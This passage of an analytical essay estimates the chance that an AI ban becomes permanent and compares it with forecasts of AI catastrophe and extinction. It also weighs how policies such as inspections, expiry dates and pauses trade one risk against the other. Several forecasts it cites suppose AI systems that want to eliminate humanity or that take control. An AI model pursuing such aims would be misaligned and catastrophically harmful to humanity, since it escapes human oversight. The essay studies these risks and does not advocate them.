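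Even a huge disaster might not produce enough caution. In October 2025, 34 Metaculus forecasters gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050.

Another forecast provides a rough check on the total. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The remaining 20% includes a permanent ban, but also technical failure, wars, an AGI too expensive to meet the panel's definition, and bans that end after 2100. If bans made up a quarter of that 20% and one in five of them never ended, the chance of a permanent ban would be 1%.

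A probability of about 1% or less therefore seems reasonable for a permanent ban. It could be several times higher if AGI takes decades to arrive, and much lower if it arrives next year.

### Estimates of AI catastrophe

The estimates of catastrophe vary even more in what they measure. The extinction figures below come from Metaculus and from Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page that lists Manifold markets.

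| Event | Chance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute, median expert |
| The same, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute, median expert |
| Humans are extinct five years after AGI | 1% | Metaculus, 168 forecasters |
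| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | 14% | Accrue, 814 traders |
| The first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | 20% | Astral Codex Ten |

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, which is more demanding than AGI because it includes robots. The experts' figures also cover disasters that humanity could recover from, which would not be existential catastrophes. The Metaculus question is too narrow, because it leaves out extinction that takes longer than five years and any future in which AI keeps people alive but powerless.

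Forecasters on these sites also have little reason to bet on extinction, because they would never receive their winnings. A reader of Kendiukhov's post points out that many such markets therefore work as "mana-weighted polls" (mana is Manifold's play money).

Alexander's estimate comes closest to covering the kind of loss Bostrom fears from a permanent ban. If the first AIs past the point of no return don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that humanity's potential is permanently curtailed anyway, for example by a dictatorship or a war on the way to superintelligence. If his 20% is treated as the chance of extinction, the total chance of either outcome is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%. Christiano's estimate of about 50% is similar, but it is for AI taking control if development continues as fast as possible.

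The middle case for a permanent ban, 0.25%, is one-fortieth of the experts' 10% for a catastrophe by 2100 with rapid progress, and the 1% from the rough check is one-tenth of it. Someone who accepted Metaculus's 1% for extinction and the high case for a ban would instead conclude that a permanent ban is five times as likely as extinction. That combination seems hard to defend, because the high case probably requires a disaster severe enough to alarm every major power, and people who expect such a disaster usually put the risk of extinction above 1%.

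Most catastrophe estimates already allow for some chance that governments intervene. Alexander considers whether his 40% chance of a pause should lower his 20% risk estimate to 12%, and decides that it shouldn't. He thinks that a pause is more likely in worlds where AI would have gone well anyway, and that it would mostly postpone the danger.

### How one policy affects both risks

The same policy can make an AI catastrophe less likely and a permanent ban more likely. Suppose better inspections double the chance that a ban is worldwide and effective, from 25% to 50%. In the middle case, the chance of a permanent ban also doubles, from 0.25% to 0.5%. If the inspections also cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%, they remove four times as much risk as they add, assuming both outcomes are equally bad.

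A measure against overshoot can also raise the risk of catastrophe. An expiry date that halved the chance of a ban never ending would lower the overall risk of a permanent ban by about 0.13 percentage points in the middle case. It would do more harm than good if it let developers resume too early and raised the risk of catastrophe by more than that.

Even a temporary pause leaves humanity exposed to other dangers. For a 30-year pause, Alexander invents a 5% chance of self-destruction from each of biological weapons, nuclear weapons and some kind of social collapse, which leaves about an 86% chance of surviving all three. If AI carries a 20% risk today and safe AGI would remove the other dangers, the pause has to cut the AI risk below about 7% to improve humanity's chances. If it only halved the AI risk, survival would fall from 80% to 77%. A five-year pause that halved the risk would raise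 survival to about 88%, because people would face the other dangers for less time.

Alexander still thinks a 30-year pause would probably do more good than harm, partly because it might also reduce the risk of dictatorship. He considers pauses of about five years "no-brainers".

Traders don't expect a long delay to be the main reason things go well. In March 2026, participants in Manifold's market on good outcomes gave a 7% chance to worldwide coordination that holds off powerful AGI until people can enhance themselves or find another way past the danger. They gave 5% to a delay long enough for researchers to solve alignment first. Both figures assume that the future turns out "okay", which the market defines as achieving at least 20% of the best attainable value. A future with a permanent ban would probably fall short of that threshold.

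### Why a small chance may still matter

In the middle case, the chance of a permanent ban is 0.25%, rising to 1.25% if a leading power adopts a ban and to 5% if the ban works worldwide. In the high case, it rises from 5% to 10% and then 20%. Someone deciding whether to campaign for a ban can start from the first figure in each case, but people drafting a worldwide treaty should use the last, because their clauses will matter only if the treaty takes effect.

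Whether the chance of permanence is 5% or 20% could decide whether the treaty is worth having. In the earlier example, where a pause cut the risk from 20% to 10%, the highest acceptable chance of permanence was about 11% if a world without AGI was worth almost nothing by comparison. That limit lies between the middle case (5%) and the high case (20%).

The stakes are also enormous for anyone who counts future generations and thinks the best futures need AGI. By Bostrom's 2003 calculation, avoiding a quarter of a percentage point of existential risk would be worth a delay of about 2.5 million years. The same calculation applies to extinction, so it gives no reason to worry more about a permanent ban than about an equally likely extinction. But it does justify adding a simple safeguard, such as a workable procedure for lifting a ban, even if a permanent ban is unlikely.
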